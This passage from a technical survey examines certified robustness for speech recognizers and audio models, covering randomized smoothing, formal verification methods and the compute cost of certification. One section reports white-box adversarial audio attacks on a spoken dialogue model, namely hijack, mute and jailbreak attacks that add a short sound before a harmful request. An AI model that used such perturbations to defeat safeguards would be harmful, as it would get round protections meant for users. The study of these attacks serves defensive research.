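Park and colleagues also tested clipping, which sets samples above 1 to 1 and samples below −1 to −1. They clipped the audio after adding noise at σ = 0.0025. Certified accuracy fell from 92.25% to 80.05% for keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental sounds. The norm of the difference between the clipped and clean audio was 272 times that of the noise for keywords and 231 times for environmental sounds.

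Most of that effect comes from the volume adjustment. Audio with an RMS level of 1 has many samples outside the range from −1 to 1, so clipping removes part of the signal itself. Multiplying the two ratios by σ gives the norm of the difference as a share of the recording's norm, which is 68% for keywords and 58% for environmental sounds, compared with only 0.25% for the noise.

A rough model of speech gives almost the same figure. Suppose the keyword takes up a third of the clip, the rest is silence, and the samples of the word follow a Laplace distribution, a common approximation for speech that has more extreme values than a normal distribution. If the whole clip has an RMS level of 1, clipping removes a signal whose norm is 66% of the clip's. At σ = 0.02, the same clipping would give a ratio of about 34 instead of 272, because the noise in the denominator is larger. If the volume adjustment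 had kept the peaks within the limits, clipping would have had almost no effect.

Distorted sound therefore probably caused the lower certified accuracy. The certificate remains valid despite the clipping step, because clipping counts as part of the base model. Park and colleagues correctly explain in their analysis that clipping changes only the certified function, not the certified set of waveform perturbations. They contradict this when they discuss their results, where they describe clipping as a change to that set.

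They report an even larger ratio, 351, for a step that rescales each noisy clip to the peak of the clean one. Their formula implies a ratio close to 1, because noise at σ = 0.0025 hardly changes the peak. Rescaling every clip to a peak of 1 would produce a ratio of about 351 if the original peaks were typically eight times the RMS level. Eight is plausible for speech, so the code may have used a different rule from the formula. Rescaling to the clean clip's RMS level gave a ratio of 0.99999, and the certificate is practically the same with or without that step.

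### Recognizing speakers

Park and colleagues write that researchers had already extended certified smoothing to transcription and to speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. The speaker recognition work tested several models on VoxCeleb 1 and 2, two large collections of celebrity interviews. It covered both classification among known speakers and few-shot recognition, in which the system gets only a few recordings of each new speaker.

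A typical speaker-recognition system converts a recording into an embedding, a vector of length 1 that should be close to the embeddings of other recordings of the same voice. It then finds the nearest stored embedding. If the smoothed system takes a vote among the noisy copies on the nearest speaker, the classifier theorem applies unchanged. The system can also average the embeddings of the noisy copies and compare the average with the stored ones, which avoids repeating the noisy runs when the list of speakers changes.

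A short argument extends the theorem to the average. Let a be the stored embedding of the right speaker, b that of a rival, and f(z) the embedding of a noisy copy z. Define

h(z) = 1/2 + f(z)·(a − b) / (2‖a − b‖).

This number, h(z), is always between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the probability that a classifier answers "a" rather than "b". Its average over the noisy copies, p, is above 1/2 exactly when the averaged embedding is closer to a than to b. The theorem applies to this classifier because it allows a base model with random output, so no perturbation with norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can bring the averaged embedding closer to b. The system's certified radius is the smallest of these radii over all the rivals.

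Averaging gives a smaller radius than voting when the model is very consistent. Suppose that a and b have a cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors of length 1) of 0.1. Even if every noisy copy produced exactly a, p would be only 0.835 and the radius 0.98σ, whereas a vote with 10,000 agreeing runs certifies 3.20σ. If the averaged embedding instead has a dot product of 0.6 with a and 0.15 with b, the radius is 0.43σ. Both radii for averaging assume that p is known exactly, and estimating it from samples would reduce them. A vote could give the larger radius in the second case too if nearly all of the noisy copies were closer to a, because how much closer they were doesn't affect the vote.

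Reducing the number of possible speakers can also increase the certified radius. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) describes an experiment that divided speakers by sex and used a separate classifier for each group. Compared with one classifier for everyone, the certified radius was 1.92 times as large for male speakers and 2.07 times as large for female speakers, a gain of about 6 dB. Certified accuracy also increased.

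These larger radii depend on the first decision, which assigns the recording to one of two groups. An attacker who can change that decision can get the wrong answer without defeating the second classifier, so the whole system is only as robust as its weaker stage unless something other than the audio determines the group. The experiment also found that training with more noise, which had worked for the paper's image classifiers, produced speaker classifiers with very low accuracy.

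### A model that listens and speaks

In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, Shamsaie and Modarressi studied a model similar to Moshi that can listen and speak at the same time, and that replies in speech without having to transcribe what it hears. An encoder converts the incoming audio into 12.5 frames a second, each a vector of 512 numbers. A quantizer replaces each frame with entries from eight codebooks, and a dialogue model with 7 billion parameters uses those entries to generate the reply.

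Noisy copies would produce many different replies, so voting on exact replies would have the same problem as voting on exact transcripts. Shamsaie and Modarressi therefore had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort each reply into one of nine types by intent. The certificate guarantees that the most likely type stays the same.

They added the noise to the encoder's output, just before the quantizer, with σ = 0.25. The theorem still applies even though the quantizer's output changes in jumps, because it doesn't require a continuous base model. With 1,000 runs for each certificate, the largest possible radius was 0.616. They report certifying 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5, where each certificate requires at least 991 of the 1,000 replies to be of the same type.

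That radius applies to the encoder's output, which still has 64,000 dimensions for ten seconds of audio. The noise has a norm of about 63, roughly 100 times the largest certified radius.

The 47.0% figure also depends on how distance is measured. The noise was larger in some directions than in others, matching how the encoder's frames spread around the codebook entries, so the certified region is an ellipsoid that is wider in the directions with more noise. Shamsaie and Modarressi give 0.5 as an ordinary L2 radius. With a cap of 0.616, the ellipsoid can contain an L2 ball of radius 0.5 only if the noise variance in its narrowest direction is at least 66% of the average. Noise that close to uniform is hard to reconcile with their description of the encoder's geometry as strongly uneven. They may have measured the 0.5 in the ellipsoid's own units, in which case the guarantee is weaker in the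 narrow directions.

The same table lists 31.5% for waveform smoothing at a radius of 0.5. If that radius is measured on the waveform, it cannot be compared with a radius measured on the encoder's output, for the same reason that waveform and log-mel certificates cannot be compared.

#### From the encoder back to the microphone

The certificate covers changes to the encoder's output, but an attacker changes the audio, so it is useful against an attack only with a limit on how much the encoder can magnify a change. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated this magnification on 10,000 five-second recordings and found a median of 2.4 and a 95th percentile of 3.7. Dividing the certified radius of 0.616 in the encoder's output by 3.7 gives a waveform radius of about 0.17.

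They express the corresponding limit relative to the masking threshold, the level at each moment and frequency below which the speech should hide an added sound. The certified limit is about 26 dB below that threshold. Their main attacks were at the threshold (0 dB), with 20 times the amplitude that the certificate covers. Even their quietest attack, at −20 dB, had twice the certified amplitude.

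The researchers proved the guarantee only for the encoder's output, and they acknowledge that its conversion to audio is not proved. One recording in twenty had an estimated magnification above 3.7, and an attacker can look for changes that the encoder magnifies more than estimated.

*Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) describes certificates for a classifier that detects the language being spoken from an encoder's hidden features, and it treats these feature certificates as the main measure of stability. Converting them into audio certificates requires dividing by a limit on how much the encoder can magnify a change in the audio. A limit that holds for every possible input makes the conversion rigorous, but it can be highly pessimistic for deep Transformer encoders, the type that most recent recognizers use. The paper therefore presents its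 audio certificates as conservative diagnostics. Adding noise directly to the waveform avoids the problem because the encoder is then part of the base model, but the base model has to tolerate that noise.

#### The deployed version has no certificate

The study's best-known numbers come from the version of the system meant for deployment, which uses noise only in training and runs once on each input. No part of the smoothing proof applies to this version. The certified version processes 1,000 noisy copies of the input for each decision.

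Shamsaie and Modarressi tested the deployed version with three kinds of white-box attack at the masking threshold. A hijack makes the model give a reply the attacker chose. A mute attack keeps it almost completely silent for ten seconds. A jailbreak adds a short sound before a harmful request to make the model comply.

| System | Hijack success | Mute success | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
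| No defense | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| Waveform smoothing | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% |
| Training on attack examples | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| Deployed version, noise in training only | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% |

The improvement is large, and performance on ordinary input drops only slightly. An automatic rating of the model's speech quality fell from 3.91 to 3.82, and the WER rose from 7.4% to 7.7%. The mute result is the easiest to trust as a measurement because the test counts silence directly instead of relying on an AI judge.

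But these are attack results, so they give only an upper bound on robustness. The attacks used 1,000 steps and five restarts, and they calculated gradients as if the quantizer left its input unchanged. With this approximation, they hijacked the undefended model nine times in ten. The approximation may work less well after training with noise, and Prescott and colleagues had to withdraw conclusions about audio codecs that relied on a similar one.

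Shamsaie and Modarressi keep the two sets of results separate, but they describe the certificate as a guaranteed floor that the measured robustness far exceeds. That floor applies only to the certified version, which takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies. The other version has the same parameters but runs only once, so the certificate doesn't limit what it can produce on a perturbed recording.

### Certifying words

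Of the studies here, only *What Was That Again?*, by Cullen and colleagues, tries to certify parts of an ordinary transcript. Its method first tests for the presence and exclusion of words, then ranks the candidate transcripts and selects one. The study covers four recognizer architectures and provides certificates for single words and whole sentences.

The first stage accumulates what Cullen and colleagues call "statistical wealth", a term from a method that tests a hypothesis by betting against it. In a smoothed recognizer, the hypothesis could be that a given word appears in at most half of the noisy transcripts. The tester would start with one unit of money and, before each run, stake part of it at even odds on the word appearing. If the hypothesis is true, the tester can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 0.001. Reaching 1,000 is therefore strong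 evidence against the hypothesis, and the tester can stop as soon as it happens.

The standard procedure fixes the number of runs in advance, whereas betting lets easy cases finish early. If a word appears in 95% of noisy transcripts, a tester who bets the best stake reaches 1,000 units after about 14 runs on average. The tester doesn't know this percentage beforehand, so a good guess at it saves runs. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026) used this approach to certify image classifiers. They trained a small model to supply the guess for each image and needed 20 times fewer samples than traditional methods.

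Fourteen runs show that the word appears in most noisy transcripts, but they certify almost no robustness to perturbations. For a certified radius of σ, the tester has to reject the hypothesis that the word appears in at most 84% of noisy transcripts. Each successful bet then adds much less evidence, so the same word needs about 120 runs. A word could therefore be called certified because it passed a statistical test or because no perturbation below a stated size can remove it, and these two meanings are very different.

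The main results of Cullen and colleagues concern ordinary performance. Their system lowered WER by up to 55% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 10% to 4.5%. It also increased recall, the share of spoken words that the transcript contains, and lowered the correlation between the recognizer's confidence and its WER. This correlation should be strongly negative, with confidence lowest when errors are most frequent, so lowering it makes the confidence score more useful for finding bad transcripts.

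Cullen and colleagues call the mechanism "certification-inspired", which fits the evidence. A 55% reduction in WER is valuable even without an attack, whereas Olivier and Raj's smoothed recognizer had a slightly higher WER on clean speech. But the reduction is not a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and it does not correspond to a specific perturbation size.

### How few answers there were

The completed certificates with a stated radius all concern a short list of answers.

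| Study | Possible answers | Noise added to | Runs per certificate | Largest possible radius | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, keywords | 12 | Waveform | 10,000 | 0.064 (65.9 dB) | 92.10%, any radius above zero |
| Park and colleagues, environmental sounds | 50 | Waveform | 10,000 | 0.064 (72.9 dB) | 65.53%, any radius above zero |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi | 9 | Encoder output | 1,000 | 0.616 (no proven SNR) | 47.0%, radius 0.5 |

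A short list of possible answers helps because the classifier can get some of a word's sounds wrong in noise and still choose correctly among 12 classes. A keyword clip also contains only one word, while an exact transcript of a sentence requires every word to be right. If each of 20 words independently had the keyword spotter's 92.10% chance of being right and certified, all 20 would be right and certified only 19% of the time. Open-vocabulary speech is also much harder than choosing among 12 classes.

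Olivier and Raj's yes-or-no question about a transcript retains far more of what was said than a list of nine intents does, even though it has fewer possible answers, because the fixed sentence can be anything and the tolerance can be small. A certificate for the nine intents allows many errors. If a spoken assistant gives the wrong departure time, the type of its reply has probably not changed, so the certificate would count the wrong and right answers as the same. The yes-or-no question has no row in the table because Olivier and Raj never computed its certificate.

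## Verification without random sampling

Smoothing runs a recognizer thousands of times, using only its outputs. Verification follows a whole region of inputs through the network and calculates a range that each intermediate value can't leave. If the final ranges show that the right label's score stays above every other label's, no input in the region can change the answer. The proof involves no sampling, so an unlucky sample can't make it wrong. However, the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so verification can fail to prove that the answer stays the same even when it does.

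### Intervals and straight lines

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. A linear layer computes a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ − 2x₂. A ReLU replaces a or b with zero if it is negative. The output is y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), and the classification is "yes" if y is above 0.2. Without an attack, y is 0.5.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks a lowest and highest value at each step:

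1. The inputs lie in [0.9, 1.1] and [0.4, 0.6].
2. After the linear layer, a lies in [0.3, 0.7] and b in [−0.3, 0.3].
3. After the ReLUs, the ranges are [0.3, 0.7] and [0, 0.3].
4. The output y therefore lies in [0, 0.7].

The proof fails because 0 is below 0.2. But the true range of y is [0.3, 0.55], so no attack exists. Step 4 combined the lowest a with the highest b, but a is lowest when x₂ is 0.6 and b is highest when x₂ is 0.4.

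This kind of error compounds with depth. For example, suppose a layer replaces two values with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. If the values stay positive, the ReLUs change nothing, and applying the layer twice returns the original values exactly but doubles the width of the intervals. After 20 layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as they should be.

Polyhedral verification reduces the loss by keeping a formula for each value as well as a range. When b lies in [−0.3, 0.3], ReLU(b) is never above the straight line 0.5b + 0.15. Substituting this line, and then the definitions of a and b, gives

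y ≥ a − 0.5b − 0.15 = 0.5x₁ − 0.15 ≥ 0.3,

which proves that the answer stays "yes". Linear layers now cost no precision at all. The loss comes from ReLUs whose input could have either sign, and from other curved functions. It still builds up, because looser ranges leave more ReLUs undecided in the next layer.

An exact method would split each undecided ReLU into its two cases and check them separately, but n undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ combinations. The leading tools therefore compute linear bounds first and split ReLUs only where the proof from those bounds fails.

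### From waveform to keyword

An audio classifier processes its input before passing it to the network. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) presents a verifier, later called PROVER, that covers both this processing and a recurrent network, which reads the frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones.

The verifier handles the Fourier transform exactly because each frequency component is a weighted sum of audio samples, which makes the transform a linear layer. Computing the energy in each frequency requires squaring, so the verifier bounds the squared value with one straight line above the curve and one below. If a value lies between 1 and 3, for example, its square lies between 4x − 4 and 4x − 3. The gap between the lines shrinks with the square of the range's width, so this step loses little precision for small perturbations. The verifier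 also bounds the logarithm with two lines, but the logarithm is steep near zero, which makes near-silent frames hard to bound.

The recurrent network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose gates are harder to verify. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another value, for instance to set how much of the memory is kept. When both factors are uncertain, their product is a curved surface, and the verifier needs one plane above it and another below. PROVER finds planes that fit closely by sampling points on the surface and solving an optimization problem. It also prepares several candidate bounds for each value and searches for the mixture that gives the strongest final proof. The sampling only helps to choose the planes, so the guarantee is still deterministic.

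On Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken keywords, the verifier certified 75% for perturbations at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB, using a classifier with 80% accuracy. If the decibels compare the largest change to any sample with the loudest sample a file can hold, −100 dB is about a third of one 16-bit step. If they are relative to the recording's own peak, the change is even smaller. A 16-bit file can't store a change that small, so the original is the only 16-bit recording inside the certified region. The certificate is useful only if the attacker can supply audio at a higher precision.

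At the highest noise level Park and colleagues used, their smoothing certificates covered simultaneous changes to every sample about six times as large as a change at −100 dB for at least 42% of keyword clips, assuming a peak eight times the RMS level. The certificates also covered much larger changes concentrated in a few samples. The classifiers differed, so this comparison of the two approaches is not a controlled test.

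Recurrent networks are also slow to verify. PROVER took 14.5 to 52 seconds on LSTMs that read small images piece by piece. In a comparison with an earlier tool, POPQORN, one version of PROVER took 65 seconds and another took 348, while POPQORN took 2,160.

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) attributes POPQORN's weak bounds to interval arithmetic, which forgets that two values depend on the same input. Its alternative, a zonotope, writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms:

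z = α₀ + α₁ε₁ + α₂ε₂ + …, with every ε between −1 and 1.

Subtracting a value from itself then gives exactly zero because the shared terms cancel, whereas interval arithmetic gives a range twice as wide as the original. For one small recurrent network, the certified perturbation was 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's. For a one-layer LSTM, the average time fell from 46.78 minutes to 2.66, a factor of about 18, although the paper also reports a factor of 23. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies a related representation, the star set, to LSTMs for audio, but again for classification rather than transcription.

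### Limits on magnification

Another approach needs less computation. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the network can magnify any change to its input, and doesn't track individual values. If the network's scores can move by at most L times the size of a perturbation, the highest-scoring output stays the highest as long as its lead is large enough.

*Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* uses this argument for a small network that reads the average of a speech encoder's output vectors, h, and names the language. Each hidden unit j computes ReLU(uⱼ·h) and adds it to the language scores with weights aⱼ. If h moves by δ, the unit's output changes by at most ‖uⱼ‖‖δ‖. Adding up the units, no score can change by more than B‖δ‖, where B is the sum of ‖aⱼ‖‖uⱼ‖. In the worst case the right language's score falls by that amount while the closest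 rival's rises by it, so the answer can't change as long as

‖δ‖ < (lead over the closest rival) / 2B.

With a lead of 4 and B = 10, the radius is 0.2. The training method penalizes an upper limit on B directly, so the limit can be read off the weights after training. Certifying a recording then takes one division.

Whisper's decoder receives the language label before it generates any words, so the label strongly affects the transcript. On a test with five languages, Whisper-small had a WER of 139.37% with its own language detector and 31.74% with the new one, using the same decoder. A certificate for the label would rule out one severe kind of failure, but it wouldn't protect the individual words.

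Dividing the 0.2 radius at the encoder's output by the encoder's Lipschitz constant gives the radius for the audio. The usual way to bound that constant is to multiply the limits for all the layers. If each of 24 layers can magnify a change by at most 1.5, the product is about 16,800, and the audio radius shrinks to 0.000012. The encoder's true magnification is normally far lower, because the change that one layer magnifies most is rarely the one that the next layer magnifies most.

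Networks can be trained so that the product stays small. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) builds on such a method, which computes the constants once and then certifies each output with little computation. Any certificate can be wrong if the program that produces it has a bug, even when the underlying theorem is correct, so this certifier's code comes with a formal proof of correctness. But it handles only dense ReLU networks, in which every value in one layer feeds every value in the next, and no leading recognizer has that design.

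### Proofs about text

The deterministic results closest to certified transcription are for models that read words in photographs. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) extended polyhedral verification to three such models, each of which outputs a sequence of letters. The first uses an LSTM and CTC, as many speech recognizers do. The second uses an LSTM decoder that feeds each predicted letter back in before predicting the next. The third is a small Transformer that predicts all the letters in parallel.

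For CTC, the verifier lists the labels it can't rule out in each frame, then checks that every combination of them collapses to the same text. It can give up as soon as a frame has more than three possible labels, because at least one of them must differ from the frame's original label and from both neighbours' labels, and some such label would change the text.

The table gives the average share of correctly read images that Shao and colleagues certified, using 200 images from each of six collections. The perturbation limit applies to each pixel, and a limit of 0.005 is at most about one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

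| Model | Limit 0.001 | Limit 0.003 | Limit 0.005 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with CTC | 97% | 73% | 40% | 49 s |
| LSTM with letters fed back | 91% | 60% | 29% | 92 s |
| Transformer | 97% | 71% | 55% | 14 s |

These certificates guarantee the exact text and, at the smallest limit, cover nearly every image. But the texts were short, and the models had only 500,000 to 700,000 parameters. Shao and colleagues had to train their own Transformer because the published ones were too large to verify.

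In both LSTM models, the certified share dropped sharply for texts of more than nine characters, because the bounds get looser with each LSTM step. In the CTC model, the number of labels that the verifier couldn't rule out grew quickly from frame to frame. Length affected the Transformer less, since a longer text doesn't make it deeper.

A ten-second recording has 500 frames, and if even 50 of them have two possible labels, there are far too many combinations to list. A program could probably avoid listing them by tracking which positions in the correct text the remaining labelings might have reached. This work grows only in proportion to the number of frames and the length of the text. Keeping the bounds tight enough for 500 frames is much harder.

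### The distance to a large recognizer

The annual competition for verification tools shows what these tools can currently attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes thirteen tools and their test problems. The Transformer image classifiers among the test problems have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Parakeet CTC 1.1B, a speech recognizer on the Open ASR Leaderboard, has more than 14,000 times as many.

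Some of the test networks are much larger. VGGNet16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, nearly as many as ten seconds of audio. Its convolutions, ReLUs and pooling are comparatively easy to bound. Even so, its inclusion in the tests doesn't mean that the tools can solve its 18 problems. A set of image generators, some with Transformer parts, have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers can vary. A large speech recognizer would combine the features that make these networks difficult to verify.

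Depth is one difficulty, for the reason the interval example showed, and attention is another. Attention, the mechanism by which each position in a Transformer draws on all the others, computes a weight for every pair of positions and multiplies those weights by other values that are themselves uncertain. With 500 frames, each of the many attention units has 250,000 weights. Shao and colleagues tightened their bounds by requiring the weights for each position to add up to 1, a constraint that interval-style bounds ignore. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, accepts Transformers and recurrent networks, but that doesn't mean it can prove anything useful about a large one.

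Token-by-token decoding is harder to verify when the choices are close. If the verifier can't prove that a token is fixed, it has to follow every token that remains possible, even if the only uncertainty is a harmless one between "OK" and "okay". Two possibilities at each of 20 steps could lead to about a million texts.

Beam search, which many recognizers use, keeps several partial transcripts at each step and discards the rest. A verifier would have to show either that the search keeps the same candidates under every allowed perturbation or that the differences never affect the final transcript. Requiring a fixed ranking of all candidates would reject many transcripts that no allowed perturbation can change, because losing candidates can switch places without affecting the result.

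Software may be improving faster than the bounds. In two months, a Stony Brook University team used the AI coding agent Claude Code to build vibecheck, the tool that placed second in the competition. It combines many established techniques with a GPU-based splitting method that may be new. Competitive verifiers have evidently become much easier to build, but vibecheck's results are for the same benchmark networks.

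### Which model the proof describes

Where verification works, it covers the ordinary output of the model that users run, while smoothing covers the most probable answer of a noisy version. The guarantee has no statistical error rate, and the model doesn't need extra runs or abstentions in everyday use. If the threat model caps the change to each sample, verification can use that cap directly, whereas a smoothing certificate needs an L2 radius √d times as large as the cap.

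The model that users run has usually still been specially trained. Shao and colleagues found that training on attack examples raised the share of inputs that could be certified but lowered ordinary accuracy. Du and colleagues found that such training made recurrent networks only slightly more provably robust, while training on interval bounds helped much more. Smoothing has a similar drawback, since its models are trained on noise, but it works with any architecture.

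A deterministic proof may not cover the network as it runs, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier competitions could in principle accept both one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample for the same problem, because the rules allowed for rounding by slightly enlarging the permitted inputs. The rules no longer include that allowance, but cases very close to a decision boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network. In speech recognition, Pizarro and colleagues found that changing the numerical precision often altered a recognizer's output on attacked audio, so a proof for one precision doesn't automatically cover another. Some tools account for rounding, and PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on a CPU.

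For larger networks and inputs, two of the competing tools, NNV and n2v, offer conformal methods, which give only probabilistic guarantees.

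## Measurements of computing cost

Sampling is the remaining option for large recognizers, but it is slow. In 2021, Olivier and Raj expected each certificate for their WER guarantee to take tens of thousands of forward passes, which they judged infeasible on their single GTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

The compute used for their attacks suggests that they could have run a small test. They ran the untargeted attack at six signal-to-noise ratios, with 800 forward and 800 backward passes per recording at each ratio, or 4,800 passes of each kind. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about as much compute as two forward passes, by the conversion in *RRISE*. The attacks therefore took the equivalent of 14,400 forward passes per recording. Certifying the same 100 recordings with 10,000 runs each would have added about 70% to that compute. Certifying the full test set, or using 100,000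 runs, would have taken far more.

### Certifying a test set

Certifying a ten-second recording with 10,000 runs means transcribing 27.8 hours of audio. This takes 1,000 seconds at 100 times real time and 33 seconds at 3,000 times. Srivastav and colleagues measured transcription speeds on one A100, a data-centre GPU. The last two columns below show the time for 10,000 runs at those speeds.

| Recognizer | Average WER | Speed (times real time) | One ten-second recording | LibriSpeech test-clean (5.4 hours) |
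|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastConformer CTC Large | 8.96% | 6,400 | 16 s | 8.4 GPU-hours |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 (a transducer) | 6.05% | 3,390 | 29 s | 16 GPU-hours |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | 3.2 min | 103 GPU-hours |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 146 | 11 min | 370 GPU-hours |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 6.62% | 54 | 31 min | 998 GPU-hours |

Certifying a benchmark offline is therefore practical. On one GPU, certifying test-clean would take less than a day with Parakeet TDT and about two weeks with Whisper. The leaderboard's eight English test sets of short recordings total about 172 hours of audio. Certifying all of them would take about 510 GPU-hours with Parakeet TDT and 11,800 with Whisper, or 16 months on a single GPU.

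At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, certifying test-clean would cost about $32 with Parakeet TDT and $740 with Whisper. Smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so a customer could also certify a commercial recognizer through a paid transcription service. OpenAI charged 0.6 cents a minute when it opened Whisper to developers in 2023. At that rate, transcribing 10,000 copies of a ten-second recording would cost $10, and certifying test-clean would cost $19,440.

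The leaderboard doesn't report energy use, but the A100's maximum rated power of 400 watts gives an approximate ceiling for the GPU. Processing test-clean would use up to 6.4 kilowatt-hours with Parakeet TDT and 148 with Whisper, not counting the rest of the server and its cooling.

All these totals are for the WER-threshold certificate, which describes a single noisy transcript. Center smoothing, which covers the system's actual output, needs about a hundred times as much computation at Kumar and Goldstein's default of 1.02 million runs. Certifying one ten-second recording would take 50 minutes with Parakeet TDT and 19 hours with Whisper. Comparing every pair among 10,000 twenty-word transcripts adds about 20 billion elementary steps, which should take well-written software less than a minute.

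### Batching and memory

The speeds in the table depend on batching, in which the GPU processes up to 64 recordings at once. *Whisfusion* (2025) reports that another recognizer, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, ran at 20 times real time on an H100 when processing one recording at a time. Srivastav and colleagues measured 148 times real time for the same model in batches on an A100, an older and slower GPU. The test recordings and software differed, but batching probably explains most of the gap. At these speeds, 10,000 runs on ten seconds of speech would take 83 minutes without batching and 11 minutes with it.

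The noisy copies used in smoothing batch well because they are all available at once and have the same length, so the GPU wastes no work on padding.

Memory limits the batch size. Srivastav and colleagues reduced it from 64 to 48, 32, 16 or fewer when a model needed more than the A100's 80 gigabytes. Most of the memory goes to the model's parameters and intermediate values, while 64 copies of a ten-second recording need only 41 megabytes at 32 bits per sample. A WER-threshold certificate needs only a running count of acceptable transcripts, so 10,000 runs take hardly more memory than one batch.

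The speeds for recognizers that output one token at a time may be too high, because Srivastav and colleagues didn't add smoothing noise. If noise in one copy makes Whisper repeat a phrase until it reaches its length limit, the rest of the batch may have to wait for that copy to finish, a problem that CTC models avoid.

### Certifying live speech

A live recording may already be perturbed when it reaches the recognizer. Certifying it can still be useful, because distance is the same in both directions. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a guarantee around the received recording also covers the clean original if the perturbation is within the certified radius.

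More GPUs can shorten the wait. With 157 GPUs, each running one batch of 64 copies, Parakeet TDT would finish 10,000 runs in about 0.2 seconds. But the total computing stays the same, and a service has to pay for it with every utterance. The table gives the number of A100s needed for 1,000 people talking continuously, at the leaderboard's speeds.

| Runs per recording | Parakeet TDT | Whisper Large v3 |
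|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 16 | 5 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 295 | 6,850 |
| 10,000 | 2,950 | 68,500 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, 10,000 runs add $5.90 to the cost of transcribing an hour of speech with Parakeet TDT and $137 with Whisper. Some high-value uses might justify the lower cost, but general-purpose transcription couldn't.

Streaming recognizers, which transcribe speech in short chunks as it arrives, also have a deadline. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) approximates their latency as

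latency ≈ built-in delay + chunk duration / speed,

and notes that the speed has to stay above real time for every chunk. Running n copies on the same hardware divides the speed by n. With one-second chunks and a speed of 3,390, processing 1,000 copies adds 0.3 seconds. With 10,000 copies, each second of speech takes almost three seconds to process, so after a minute of talking the transcript is about two minutes behind. Real delays would be longer, because the leaderboard measured complete recordings and short chunks are less efficient.

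Small devices have even less spare computing capacity. If a phone runs a recognizer at five times real-time speed, it can process at most five noisy copies of the audio while the speaker talks. A certificate with a 0.001 chance of error requires at least ten copies, so the phone would have to finish it after the speaker stops.

### Transcribing with the smoothed model

Even without certificates, a smoothed recognizer usually needs several runs to produce each transcript, and such runs can account for most of the computation. For an image classifier, Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the certification step from 1,950 forward passes to one, but the whole process still took 51 because choosing the label required a vote over 50 noisy copies of the image.

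Randomized smoothing can add little delay to speech recognition. NVIDIA reports that its recognizer has a latency of 0.04 seconds for one audio stream and 0.067 seconds for 64 streams at once. If those 64 streams were noisy copies of one person's speech, that person would wait 0.027 seconds longer, but the hardware would serve one user instead of 64.

Combining the transcripts with ROVER also takes time. Olivier and Raj found that its running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, probably because it merges them one at a time into an alignment that keeps getting larger. The time was negligible for 16 transcripts but impractically long beyond 50, and the public version of the software is limited to 50 by default. The software doesn't use the GPU, so a better implementation would help, but Olivier and Raj think the faster-than-linear growth is probably unavoidable.

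This limit has little effect on accuracy. With DeepSpeech2 and noise at σ = 0.01, voting lowered the WER from 27% for a single run to 21% with eight transcripts and 20% with 16, with no further improvement at 32. At σ = 0.02, it lowered the WER from 63% to 52% with eight transcripts and 50% with 16 or 32. Choosing the most common whole sentence among 100 runs did not help, giving 27% at σ = 0.01 and 69% at σ = 0.02. Averaging the network's letter scores over 100 runs helped only slightly, giving 25% and 62%.

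ROVER also doesn't slow down certification, which compares each transcript separately with one fixed sentence. ROVER may help choose that sentence, but this takes only a few transcripts.

The option that requires the least computation is to add noise to each utterance, run the recognizer once and return the result. Olivier and Raj's guarantee covers this output, though only with a probability above one half. The service's developers can certify a test set offline. Shamsaie and Modarressi's deployed dialogue model also runs once, but without noise, so no smoothing certificate applies to it.

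### The cost in accuracy

Smoothing also makes transcripts less accurate when there is no attack. Olivier and Raj measured word error rate (WER) on all of test-clean for DeepSpeech2 and a more accurate Transformer. "Enhancement" means a classical filter that estimates the noise and removes some of it before recognition, and "vote" means combining the transcripts from 16 runs with ROVER.

| Recognizer | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
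|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2 (9.7% without noise) | 27% | 63% |
| – with vote | 20% | 50% |
| – with enhancement | 17% | 33% |
| – with enhancement and vote | 14% | 26% |
| – with noise training | 11% | 16% |
| – with noise training and enhancement | 12% | 18% |
| – with noise training and vote | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer (5.7% without noise) | 12% | 35% |
| – with enhancement | 9.1% | 19% |
| – with enhancement and vote | 8.1% | 15% |

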